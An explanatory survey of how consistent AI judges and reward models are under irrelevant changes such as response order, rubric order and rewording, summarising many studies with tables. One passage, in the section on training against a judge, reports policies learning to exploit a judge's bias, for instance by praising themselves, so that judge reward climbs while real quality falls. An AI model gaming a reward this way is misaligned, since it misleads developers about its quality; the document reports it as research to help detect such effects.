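# Making AI judges and reward models ignore irrelevant changes

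## What does it mean for an AI judge to be consistent?

An AI judge is a model that grades what other models write. Developers use AI judges because an essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. Some AI judges are reward models, which take a prompt and a response and return a number, higher for a better response. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes the usual reward model as a pretrained language model with one extra layer on top, which turns the model's internal state into a single score. Others are LLM judges, large language models that developers prompt or train to grade. An LLM judge gives its verdict as text, so it can also give reasons. Some models fall between the two types because they write no verdict and instead use the probability of a word such as "yes" as the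 score.

A pairwise judge reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie, while a pointwise judge scores one response alone. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the trade-off. Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models compared. Pointwise judging scales better but can miss small differences between two responses, and its scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when someone replaces the judge.

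Researchers use these verdicts mainly to evaluate and train models. To evaluate models, they rank them by how often a judge prefers their responses. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) calls this the dominant way of evaluating language models. When judges are used for training with reinforcement learning, the model in training (the "policy") writes responses, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

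Researchers have questioned the consistency of AI judges for about as long as they have used them. In May 2023, in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, Wang, Li and colleagues had ChatGPT compare two models' responses to 80 questions. On 66 of them, its verdict changed when they swapped the order of the responses, even though they had told it in the prompt to ignore the order. A month later, Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge", found order effects in all three judges they tried.

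### How a reward model turns preferences into scores

Most reward models learn from pairs in which a person has marked the better response. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams, links those choices to scores:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the two responses, and r₁ and r₂ are the scores the reward model gives them for that prompt. The left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂. The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model so that the responses people chose get high probabilities.

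*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to derive this formula. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each value and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's two biases has a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry probability. On this reading, the randomness in the formula comes from differences between annotators.

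A reward model of this kind reads each response separately, so the order of the responses cannot affect its scores. If y₁ has a 0.9 probability of being preferred to y₂, then y₂ has a 0.1 probability of being preferred to y₁. Order effects are therefore a problem for judges that read both responses at once. The formula also depends only on the difference between the two scores. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, adding the same constant to both scores for a prompt leaves every probability unchanged. Preference data thus determine which response should score higher, and by how much, but not the overall level of the scores for a given prompt.

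### Changes that should not matter

An irrelevant transformation is a change to the judge's input that should not change which response it prefers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, give a formal version. Write z for what the judge reads, c for the criterion it is applying, and V*(z, c) for the correct verdict. A transformation T is irrelevant for c if

V*(T(z), c) = V*(z, c) for every input z under consideration.

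A change is irrelevant to a task if it leaves the correct verdict the same, regardless of how any particular judge responds. A judge is consistent under that change if its own verdict also stays the same.

A verdict can stay the same while the text that expresses it changes. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) handles this by reading the equals sign as equivalence for the purposes of the task. In pairwise judging, two verdicts are equivalent when they choose the same response, whether it is labelled A or B. Suppose the prompt is "How many legs does a spider have?" and the two responses are "Eight." and "Six, like any insect." The table gives invented results for a reward model and an LLM judge that both behave well.

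| Change to the input | Score of "Eight." | Score of "Six, like any insect." | LLM judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None ("Eight." is response A) | 2.1 | −0.4 | A |
| The responses trade places | 2.1 | −0.4 | B |
| Both responses gain quotation marks | 1.6 | −0.7 | A |

After the two responses swap places, the LLM judge has to change its letter from A to B to keep choosing "Eight." A judge that answers A both times has picked a different response each time. If it systematically favors the response in a particular position, it has a position bias. A judge's swap consistency is the share of pairs on which it prefers the same response in both orders.

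The last row is a harder case because the reward model lowered both scores, which is not obviously a mistake. In *reWordBench*, a benchmark that tests reward models on altered inputs, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) start by requiring similar scores for a response and its altered version. But they note that putting quotation marks around a whole response keeps its meaning while arguably making its style worse, which would justify a lower score. They therefore mainly test whether the ranking stays the same. Both responses in the table gain quotation marks, so "Eight." should still score higher. Its lead shrinks from 2.5 to 2.3, and the probability that a person prefers it goes from 92% to 91%. If the scores had become 0.2 and 0.5, the ranking would have reversed, which a dislike of the quotation marks could not justify. Another of the benchmark's transformations renames the variables in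 a piece of code and strips out the spaces. Both programs still run and are equally unpleasant to read, so their ranking should also stay the same.

The Bradley-Terry formula gives another reason to prefer the weaker demand. Training doesn't fix the overall level of the scores for each prompt, so rewording a prompt may raise or lower the scores of all its responses by the same amount without contradicting any of the preferences the model learned from. Sun and colleagues go further and argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, because its purpose is to identify the better one.

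That is true when the model only has to pick a winner. It is less convincing for reinforcement learning, where the size of a reward usually affects how strongly the policy learns from it. A reward model would still pass a ranking test if its lead for "Eight." fell from 2.5 to 0.1. The argument about shared penalties also works only if the change affects both responses alike. If only one response has quotation marks around it, they could fairly decide a close contest.

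### What counts as irrelevant depends on the task

The order in which a judge reads two responses has no bearing on their quality, but it can still predict which one is labeled correct. Norman and colleagues note that RewardBench, a widely used test set for reward models, listed the correct response first in every pair, so they had to shuffle the positions before testing LLM judges on it. Because of this defect, a judge that always chose the first response would have got a perfect score on the unshuffled set.

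Changes in length, layout and wording are less simple. One prompt in reWordBench is a request for two animal species that live in the ocean. The preferred response names two, and the rejected one is longer because it names three. A judge should react to that extra length, since it comes from a failure to follow the instruction. Chen and colleagues make the same point about formality. Rewriting a claim more formally is irrelevant if the judge is checking whether the evidence supports it, but relevant if the judge is grading tone. The size of an edit doesn't determine its relevance either, since changing "some" to "all" can reverse the correct verdict while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave it unchanged. For this reason Chen and colleagues had people, rather than a model, decide which of their edits should change the verdict.

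A similar distinction appears in work on training. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, divide the attributes of a response into causal ones, such as factual accuracy, which determine its quality for a given question, and spurious ones, such as length or formatting, which only correlate with human preferences in the training data. They assume that the link between causal attributes and quality would survive a change of annotators or of the models writing the responses, while the spurious correlations might not. The same attribute can be causal for one question and spurious for another. In what follows, a cue is a feature of the input that affects a verdict without being evidence of quality in that case.

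### Repeatability, invariance, sensitivity and accuracy

People use "consistent" to mean several different properties, and a judge can have some without the others. Repeatability means giving the same verdict when shown exactly the same input again. Invariance means keeping the same verdict when the input changes in an irrelevant way, and swap consistency is one measure of it. Sensitivity is how reliably the verdict changes when something relevant changes. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct.

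A judge can be highly repeatable without being invariant. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges, and one of them, Qwen 3 8B, had a test-retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1. Yet when they showed it every pair in both orders, it chose one of the two positions about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would have chosen each equally often. The high repeatability is not very surprising. They ran all the judges at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a model that favours one position will do so on every run.

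A judge with low repeatability often changes its verdict on identical inputs, so it will also seem to react to a swap, even if order has no effect on it. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) therefore repeated a sample of its queries three times before measuring position bias, and treats stable repeats as a precondition for interpreting the results. A judge's repeat noise is the rate at which its verdicts change on identical inputs.

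An invariant judge is not necessarily sensitive either. A pointwise judge that gives every response 7 out of 10 is invariant but useless. Chen and colleagues prove that a judge can combine any level of invariance with any level of sensitivity. Their proof uses an artificial judge that is told which kind of edit produced its input and flips its verdict with a probability that depends on the kind of edit. This shows that neither property mathematically constrains the other, but the two could still be correlated in real judges.

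They asked seven LLM judges whether scientific claims went beyond the evidence, then edited the claims, for instance by deleting a hedge such as "may" or widening the population a claim covered. When the judges were compared at an invariance of at least 0.90, invariance was 0.945 and sensitivity was 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that should have changed their verdict. This is one fairly subtle kind of judgment, and sensitivity to a plain factual error could well be higher.

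If one response really is better and a judge changes its preference when their order is swapped, one of its two verdicts must be wrong. Inconsistency therefore reveals errors even when nobody knows the right answer. But a consistent judge can still be inaccurate. A judge that always picks the longer response would choose "Six, like any insect." on every run and in both orders, and it would be wrong every time. Zheng and colleagues found that adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's swap consistency from 65.0% to 77.5%, but they kept the plain prompt for their main experiments, partly because higher consistency might not mean higher accuracy.

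A judge that was right about every possible input would also be invariant and sensitive. But test sets contain a limited number of inputs, usually in one wording and one layout, so a high score doesn't show that a judge has either property. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore reports accuracy and robustness to bias separately.

### Why training against a judge raises the stakes

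In evaluation, some inconsistency cancels out. If researchers assign positions at random and run enough comparisons, position bias helps and hurts each model about equally often. Inconsistency does more harm in training, because the policy changes in response to the judge's errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as the sum of the true reward, a bias and random noise. Noise favours no particular kind of response, so it mostly averages out over many samples. A bias towards some feature raises the score every time the feature appears, so the policy learns to produce it.

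One experiment added a known bias to an LLM judge by giving a fixed bonus to any response with a chosen feature, such as praise for itself. A small model, Qwen3-4B, was then trained against the altered judge in eight settings. In six of them, the model learned to exploit the bonus, and the judge's reward kept climbing while the reward without the bonus stalled or fell. On HealthBench, a test of medical responses, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training with the unaltered judge, but only 36.1 after training with the judge that rewarded self-praise. In the other two settings, the model never exploited the bonus, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature by chance.

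It also matters whether the policy controls the cue. A policy can write longer responses or praise itself, but it cannot choose whether its response appears first. If positions are randomised, position bias mainly makes the training signal less accurate, while the policy can learn to exploit a bias towards something in the text.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how often policies will exploit it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained policies against two judges, and the policies exploited the more accurate judge more often. A fixed test set contains only responses that existed before training began, and *EvoRS* (2026) argues that developers have to check a judge on the responses the policy writes as it changes.

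## How much does the order of the responses change the verdict?

Swapping two responses flips an LLM judge's verdict, meaning it changes which response the judge prefers, on about 1% of pairs in some experiments and on more than 75% in others. The rate varies partly because the judges differ and partly because the pairs do. A judge usually keeps its choice when it sees a clear difference in quality, but the order can change that choice when the difference is small.

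### Consistency, repeatability and direction

Shi and colleagues collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges, most of them models from 2023 and 2024. The judges compared responses from about 40 models on 22 tasks from MTBench, a set of chat questions, and DevBench, which covers software development. One of the two responses always came from the model Vicuna-13B on MTBench and from a human on DevBench.

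The study introduced three measures. Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs that give the judge's most common verdict, so a judge that never varies scores 1. Position consistency is another name for swap consistency. Preference fairness runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the response shown first, to 1, for a judge that always picks the response shown second. If a judge picks the response shown second in both orders on r pairs, and the response shown first in both orders on p pairs, the score before rescaling is (r² − p²) / (r + p), which simplifies to r − p.

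The table gives each judge's result on MTBench, then on DevBench.

| Judge | Repetition stability | Swap consistency | Preference fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.83 | 0.02 / −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.82 / 0.76 | 0.01 / 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.80 | −0.12 / −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.89 | −0.05 / −0.03 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.57 / 0.23 | 0.18 / 0.75 |

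GPT-4 gave its usual verdict on 97% of repeated runs, but swapping the order of the responses changed its verdict on 18% of the MTBench pairs. About as many of those changes favoured the first position as the second. Claude 3 Haiku changed its verdict on 77% of the DevBench pairs, nearly always because it chose whichever response came second in both orders. Gemini 1.5 Flash had a high consistency score of 0.92 on DevBench, but that score is based on very few verdicts because 96% of its outputs there were errors.

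### A preference for a position, or no preference at all?

When the order of the responses is swapped, the verdict can flip because the judge favors one position, or because it rates the responses about equally good and picks more or less at random each time.

Indecision alone cannot explain very high flip rates. Suppose a judge ignores the order and picks a given response with probability p. On two independent readings, it will choose different responses with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50%. If it can also declare a tie, the limit rises to two thirds, reached when all three verdicts are equally likely. *mimeo* (2026) notes that chance agreement depends on how often a judge declares ties, so flip rates from tests with and without ties are not directly comparable.

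*Who Judges Matters* (2026) applied the 50% limit to a panel that included Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges. Across the panel, 55.4% of pairs flipped. By the study's estimate, about 88% of Gemma's choices were made simply by picking the first response. Llama and Qwen had flip rates below 50%, which could come from either a mild position bias or indecision. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of 1,120 pairs and allowed ties. Llama 3 8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76.2% of the pairs, Qwen3-4B on 44.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25.3%. Only Llama 3 8B's rate is above two thirds, the limit when ties are allowed, so the other two rates don't prove an order effect without further evidence.

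Running the same input twice helps show how many reversals are due to order, since a judge may change its verdict even when nothing else changes. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026), which tested judges of edited images, qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts when the order was swapped and 10.5% when the input was repeated unchanged. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) instead compared swapping the order with adding a neutral note, a stricter control because any change to a prompt might affect the verdict. Across all its judges, the odds of a reversal were 4.7 times as high after a swap as after the addition of a note.

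Low repeat noise still doesn't prove that a judge prefers a position. At temperature 0, an undecided judge may give the same verdict every time it is given the same input, then flip after a swap because the swapped prompt is a new input. The direction of the flips is more informative, because indecision should produce about as many flips towards the first position as towards the second, while a position bias pushes most of them one way.

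Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, put this idea into a statistical model. Write θ for how much better response A is than response B, and β for the judge's preference for whichever response comes first. Leaving ties aside, the log-odds that the judge picks A are

2θ + 2β when A comes first, and 2θ − 2β when A comes second.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of β and leaves θ unchanged, so verdicts from both orders can separate the two. With only one order, the effect of a good response can't be distinguished from the effect of a favorable position. A negative β means the judge favors the response shown second.

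They fitted the model to verdicts on 1,000 pairs of news summaries, with three judges at temperature 0.

| Judge | β | Pairs affected by order | First summary chosen twice | Second summary chosen twice | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.11 | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −2.35 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The other changes include moves between a win and a tie. For two equally good summaries, a β of −2.35 gives odds of e^4.7, or about 110 to 1, in favor of the one shown second. The model also predicts that, whatever the quality of the summaries, picking whichever is shown second in both orders should be e^(−4β) times as common as picking whichever is shown first in both. For GPT-4o-mini, the predicted ratio is 9.8 and the observed ratio is 10.1.

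Claude Haiku 4.5 therefore chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 79.4% of all pairs, or 87.4% of the pairs that order affected. This result is extreme and may not hold for other prompts. Norman and colleagues measured how far a judge's share of first-position verdicts strays from one half, and found only 0.041 for the same model. In the summary experiment, that figure would be at least 0.29. Zhang and colleagues told the judges to output only a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. That or the difference in material could explain the gap, but neither study tested these explanations.

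The favored position also varies between judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that most of their judges favored the first response, whereas all three judges in the table above lean towards the second. The favored position can vary even for a single model. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini mostly preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions, and Shi and colleagues found that GPT-4 leaned very slightly towards the second response on MTBench and towards the first on DevBench.

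These experiments show that the direction of the bias depends on the combination of judge and task, but they don't isolate the reason. Part of the cause is probably how a model's attention mechanism handles position, since Shi and colleagues cite methods that remove the bias by altering that mechanism. Differences in training could then lead models to favor different positions. A correction fitted to one judge on one task may therefore be too weak for another judge or task, or may even make the bias worse.

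### Close contests and hard questions

The formula from *BayesJudge* suggests why some pairs flip more than others. If we ignore randomness and ties, the judge keeps its choice when θ is larger in size than β, and follows its preferred position when θ is smaller. In practice, only differences the judge can detect matter. If one solution to a hard mathematics problem is right and another is wrong, a judge that can't follow the mathematics will still see them as close in quality.

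Shi and colleagues found that swap consistency rose with the gap in quality between the two responses, while the length of the responses and the prompt had very little effect. The evidence on quality is weaker than it looks, because the way they measured the gap guarantees some of its relationship with consistency. They estimated the gap from how often the judge preferred each model, and counted every flipped pair as half a win for each. If a judge flipped on every pair, both models would have a win rate of 50% and the estimated gap would be zero.

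Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by controlling which models wrote the responses. They collected six responses to each of 650 questions. In the easy set, the six came from models ranging in ability from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. Inconsistency was roughly three times as high on the hard set, where even GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of pairs. People also had an inconsistency rate of up to 33.2% on complex tasks. The hard set matters for training because a judge in reinforcement learning typically compares several responses from one policy.

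A judge's confidence can also show which comparisons are close. *FrontierFinance* (2026) had three judges compare finance questions by difficulty, then repeated 20,000 of the comparisons with the order of the questions reversed. Overall, 7% of the panel's verdicts flipped. The rate was 28% when confidence was lowest, 11% when it was in the middle and 2% when it was highest. The final ranking barely changed (the rank correlation was 0.996), partly because the ranking method already gave low-confidence verdicts little weight.

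*LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on very close comparisons, between two versions of a response that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. The eight judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered six questions about each pair, such as which version read more smoothly and which they preferred overall. On average, their verdicts were inconsistent when the order was swapped in 31.40% of comparisons. The best judge's rate was 24.36%. Inconsistent verdicts were more common when the advertisement had no sponsorship label (33.87%) than when it had one (28.93%).

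People in aggregate have stable preferences about where an advertisement should go. When Ai and colleagues split their human data in half at random, the two halves gave very similar overall preferences among the positions, with a reliability of at least 0.966. Some comparisons may still have no clear winner, so some of the 31.40% may be reasonable indecision.

A benchmark by @LechMazur (2026) has judges compare two lightly edited versions of the same story. It uses 193 story pairs, according to *Ingest*, an outside description of the benchmark. When the order was swapped, the median model reversed its verdict on 45% of the pairs where it made a decisive choice. GPT-5.4 had the highest rate, at 66%. A judge that chose at random, regardless of order, would reverse its verdict at most 50% of the time on average, so order must have influenced GPT-5.4.

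The effect of order also depends on what the judge is asked to assess. In one experiment in *mimeo*, grok-4.6 gave the same verdict after the responses were swapped on 60% of pairs when the question was about quality, and on 93% when it was about what the study calls alignment. Developers therefore can't use a single swap test to certify a judge for every question they might ask it.

### Order effects when there is only one response

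Scoring responses one at a time means there is no response order to affect the verdict, but the prompt still contains other lists. A rubric, for example, usually describes what deserves each score from 1 to 5. The judge picks from these options as it would in a multiple-choice test, and it may favor those at a particular place in the list.

Position bias is hard to see in ordinary scores. If a judge often picks the fourth option, it may favor fourth place, or many of the responses may deserve a 4. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities with a method called balanced permutation. The method starts with the score options in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and repeatedly moves the first one to the end, which gives five orders. Doing the same with the reversed list gives five more. Each score now appears in each place exactly twice, so a judge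 that picks 4 for a response in all ten orders will have chosen each place 20% of the time. Any systematic departure from 20% must come from the order, even if the true scores are heavily skewed.

The direction and size of the bias varied across six open-weight judges. On the news summaries of SummEval, Gemma-3-27B picked the option listed last 31.4% of the time and the option listed first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first option, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All the judges saw the same prompts, so the layout of the rubric can't by itself explain the direction of the bias. Changing the number of options didn't remove the bias. For five of the six judges, it was smallest with three or five options and larger with two or nine.

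The order of the criteria also matters when a prompt asks for several scores at once, such as coherence, fluency and relevance. Xu and colleagues rotated the list of criteria in the same balanced way and tested whether each criterion's position affected its score. It did in 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion. In the largest case, Qwen3.5-9B's average score for one criterion moved by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

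To see whether such shifts affect decisions, they ranked four responses to each prompt twice, first by scores averaged over the balanced orders of the rubric options and then by scores from the standard order alone. The top response changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. It changed on 21% to 38% of prompts even for GPT-OSS-120B, which showed almost no overall preference for any position, so position bias in the strict sense can't be the only cause. Some of the changes may come from ties, which are common among whole-number scores from a single order and are broken by averaging over ten orders. Order can also raise or lower individual scores without favoring any position on average.

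### Are stronger judges less affected?

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested the effect of upgrading a judge, using 419 pairs from LLMBar, a benchmark with some responses that look good but don't follow the instruction. Swapping the order of the responses changed Qwen3-1.7B's verdict on 32.0% of the pairs, compared with 11.7% to 14.7% for four successive releases of the larger MiniMax model. The newest release, MiniMax-M2.7, had the highest rate of the four, so a newer version of a model isn't always a more consistent judge.

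Accuracy and flip rate had a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because every flip includes one wrong verdict. If a judge's accuracy over both orders is 90%, its flip rate can't exceed 20%. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong. Qwen3-1.7B kept its choice on 68% of pairs but was right on only 46%, so it must often have preferred the wrong response in both orders.

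Larger models also seem to be less affected by order in tasks other than judging. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the correct answer to multiple-choice questions through positions A to D. With no worked examples, this changed the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B by up to 15.3 percentage points and that of GPT-5.2 by up to 3.6. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the smaller model's gap to 5.1 points. However, results in English may not carry over to other languages. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.2's gap was 3.6 points in English and 20.8 in Chinese.

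Li and colleagues call models that reason at length before answering "nearly immune" to position bias, but the evidence from judges is less encouraging. On Xu and colleagues' measure, the bias of GPT-OSS-20B on a set of stories was 151 at low reasoning effort, 43 at medium and 58 at high. Feng and colleagues found that deeper reasoning made judges only slightly more consistent.

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (September 2026) includes current frontier models. It swapped the order of the responses in 1,500 pairs from RewardBench and 350 from JudgeBench, which uses difficult questions in reasoning, mathematics, coding and other subjects.

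| Judge | Flip rate on RewardBench | Flip rate on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 10.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7% | 26.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 6.1% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The harder questions roughly tripled the flip rate for GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS 120B but made little difference for the newest OpenAI models. This fits the idea that a judge flips when it can't tell which response is better, since a model that can solve the problems can easily tell a right solution from a wrong one.

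Frontier judges can still have a problem with order. GPT-5.4 flipped on only about 5% of pairs in these two benchmarks, where one response is right or clearly better. Its error rate in LLMAdBench was at least 24%, and it flipped on 66% of decisive pairs in the story benchmark. GPT-6 Astra may also be steadier on near-identical responses, but LLMAdBench did not include it and the story results date from April 2026. Developers who use a judge to choose among similar responses from one policy should therefore measure its flip rate on those responses, because a rate from RewardBench is likely to be too low.

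## How much do the wording and answer format of the instructions change the verdict?

For a typical judge, rewording a yes-or-no question changes roughly one verdict in ten, and rewording a request for a five-point rating changes about one in four. Changing the answer format can also produce contradictory verdicts. For example, a judge may score one response higher but choose the other when comparing the two directly.

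### Two wordings of the same question

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured how rewording the instructions affects 25 LLM judges. The judges were given 880 items from existing human-labelled datasets. Each task had five versions of its instructions, and the judges saw the same item under two of them. One pair reads "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." and "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

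A judge's score is the share of items on which both instructions produce the same decision. Correctness plays no part in it. To allow for repeat noise, they also sent an instruction a second time, unchanged, and calculated

Δ = agreement between two wordings − agreement between two runs of one wording.

Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same coherence rating on 79.2% of items after rewording and on 99.8% after a plain repeat, so its Δ was −20.6 percentage points. The table averages Δ over the judges with low enough repeat noise.

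| Task | Items | What the judge does | Average Δ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 250 | Rates a summary from 1 to 5 | −18.1 |
| Factuality | 250 | Says whether a statement is correct | −5.7 |
| Preference | 130 | Chooses the better of two responses | −4.5 |
| Relevance | 250 | Chooses the passage that better answers a query | −3.4 |

Models from one developer share training data and methods, so the 25 judges aren't independent evidence. Once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the losses on coherence and factuality were clearly larger than 2 points, the smallest loss they consider important in practice. Judges also differed a lot. On coherence, Llama 3 8B lost 33.2 points and Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 6.2. Larger models weren't reliably steadier. Qwen3 32B lost more on relevance than the 14B and 8B versions. The study included no OpenAI models.

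All this assumes that the two instructions in each pair mean the same thing. The study checked that each pair offered the same answers with the same meanings, but nobody independently rated the pairs for equivalence. In an earlier version, since withdrawn, one factuality instruction was to say whether a response contained errors. A judge that was right both times therefore had to answer "yes" to one instruction and "no" to the other, and the scoring counted this as a flip. The apparent flip rate was almost the same for every judge, which pointed to a fault in the test.

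### How repeat noise can hide a wording effect

Subtracting repeat noise seems fair, but it can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. Suppose a judge gives answer k with probability p_k under one wording and q_k under the other. Two different wordings agree with probability Σ p_k q_k, while two runs of one wording agree with probability Σ p_k² or Σ q_k². Taking the average of the last two and subtracting it from the first gives the expected result for one item:

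Δ = −½ Σ (p_k − q_k)²

If rewording moves a judge from 100% yes to 0% yes, Δ is −1. If it moves the judge from 60% yes to 40% yes, Δ is only −0.04, although the more likely answer changes in both cases. Under the formula, Δ is never positive on average, so its size matters more than whether it is below zero.

For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results where two runs of the same instruction agreed less than 90% of the time, which excludes 11 of their 98 combinations of judge and task. They also ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, software that sent it items in batches of fifty and didn't let the researchers control temperature. On coherence, agreement fell to 68.4% for repeats and 56.0% across wordings. The measured loss from rewording, which is the difference between these two rates, shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4 even though both rates had fallen.

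At ordinary settings, a judge's verdicts can vary substantially when the same comparison is repeated. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compared each of 29 pairs of responses fifty times at temperature 1. On average, 13.3% and 13.9% of their verdicts, respectively, differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. At temperature 0, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. These figures somewhat overstate the variation due to repetition alone, because the experiment also randomised the order of the responses between runs.

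The same study tried a second prompt template on ten questions, with 20 runs per judge and template. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. The study did not check how often two batches of 20 runs with the same template would produce different majorities, so it is unclear how many of these changes the wording caused. On a question where a judge is nearly evenly split, the majority would often change by chance.

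### Why ratings change more than yes-or-no answers

A five-point scale gives a judge more ways to change its answer. To see how much this matters, Bellibatlu and colleagues converted the coherence ratings to two categories, counting 4 and 5 as high and the rest as low. The average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4, only slightly more than the loss on factuality. Most of the original disagreements were one-point changes.

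The low losses on the two-option tasks could reflect steady judgment or just coarse answers, so they don't mean that developers should trust yes-or-no judges more. If rewording lowers a judge's confidence that a statement is true from 95% to 55%, its answer is still yes. On a rating scale, the same drop could change the score from 5 to 4.

Coherence was also hard to judge accurately. The best judge matched the human rating on 45.2% of items, while always answering 4 would have matched on 34.8%. As with order effects, a judge's verdict is easy to change when it can barely tell two options apart.

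### Larger effects with freer rewording

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) found much weaker agreement in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took prompts from six established families of judges, which assess text such as dialogue, summaries and answers to factual questions, and had Claude 3 Opus write four new versions of each prompt. Combining the prompts with 12 datasets and five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, gave 825 test conditions.

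Fleiss' kappa measures agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Five runs with an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. Human annotators who received the reworded instructions reached 0.80. Across the five wordings, the models averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by type of judgment, though the paper's overall figure is 0.24. Agreement was highest (0.69) when judges checked whether an answer followed from supplied evidence, and lowest (0.26) when they assessed the general quality of a dialogue.

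Part of the contrast with *JudgeSense* comes from how agreement is measured. Suppose two wordings produce the same yes-or-no answer on 90% of items. If half the judge's answers are yes, chance alone would give 50% agreement, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. If 90% are yes, chance would give 82% agreement, and kappa is only 0.44.

The rewording was also freer. People who rated whether pairs of these prompts asked for the same evaluation gave an average score of 76 out of 100, so some changes in verdict may be reasonable responses to slightly different requests. But the human annotators had the same instructions and agreed far more often than the models did, which suggests that differences in meaning explain only part of the result.

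Wording barely changed the overall correlation between a judge's scores and human scores. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording raised the correlation by at most 0.02 over the original. Many individual verdicts can therefore change with little effect on the statistic that researchers usually report.

Rankings were less stable across wordings. Subasic and colleagues had one judge rank four models under all five wordings. When it graded the correctness of answers to factual questions, 43.3% of rank positions changed between wordings, and one model placed anywhere from first to fourth. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed. This may be because the models were closer in quality on the factual questions, so small changes in score could reorder them.

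### Does combining several wordings help?

The proposed remedy is to ask with all five wordings and accept a verdict only if more than half of them produce it. On the three datasets, the results correlated with human scores at 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, compared with 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 for the average of the five scores.

The comparison favors the majority rule, because the rule gives no verdict when no majority exists, and those items are probably the hardest. Subasic and colleagues also tested a version that covers every item by using the average in those cases. It scored 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, which is better than plain averaging on one dataset and worse on two. They did not compare five wordings with five runs of a single wording, so some of the benefit may come from asking more than once.

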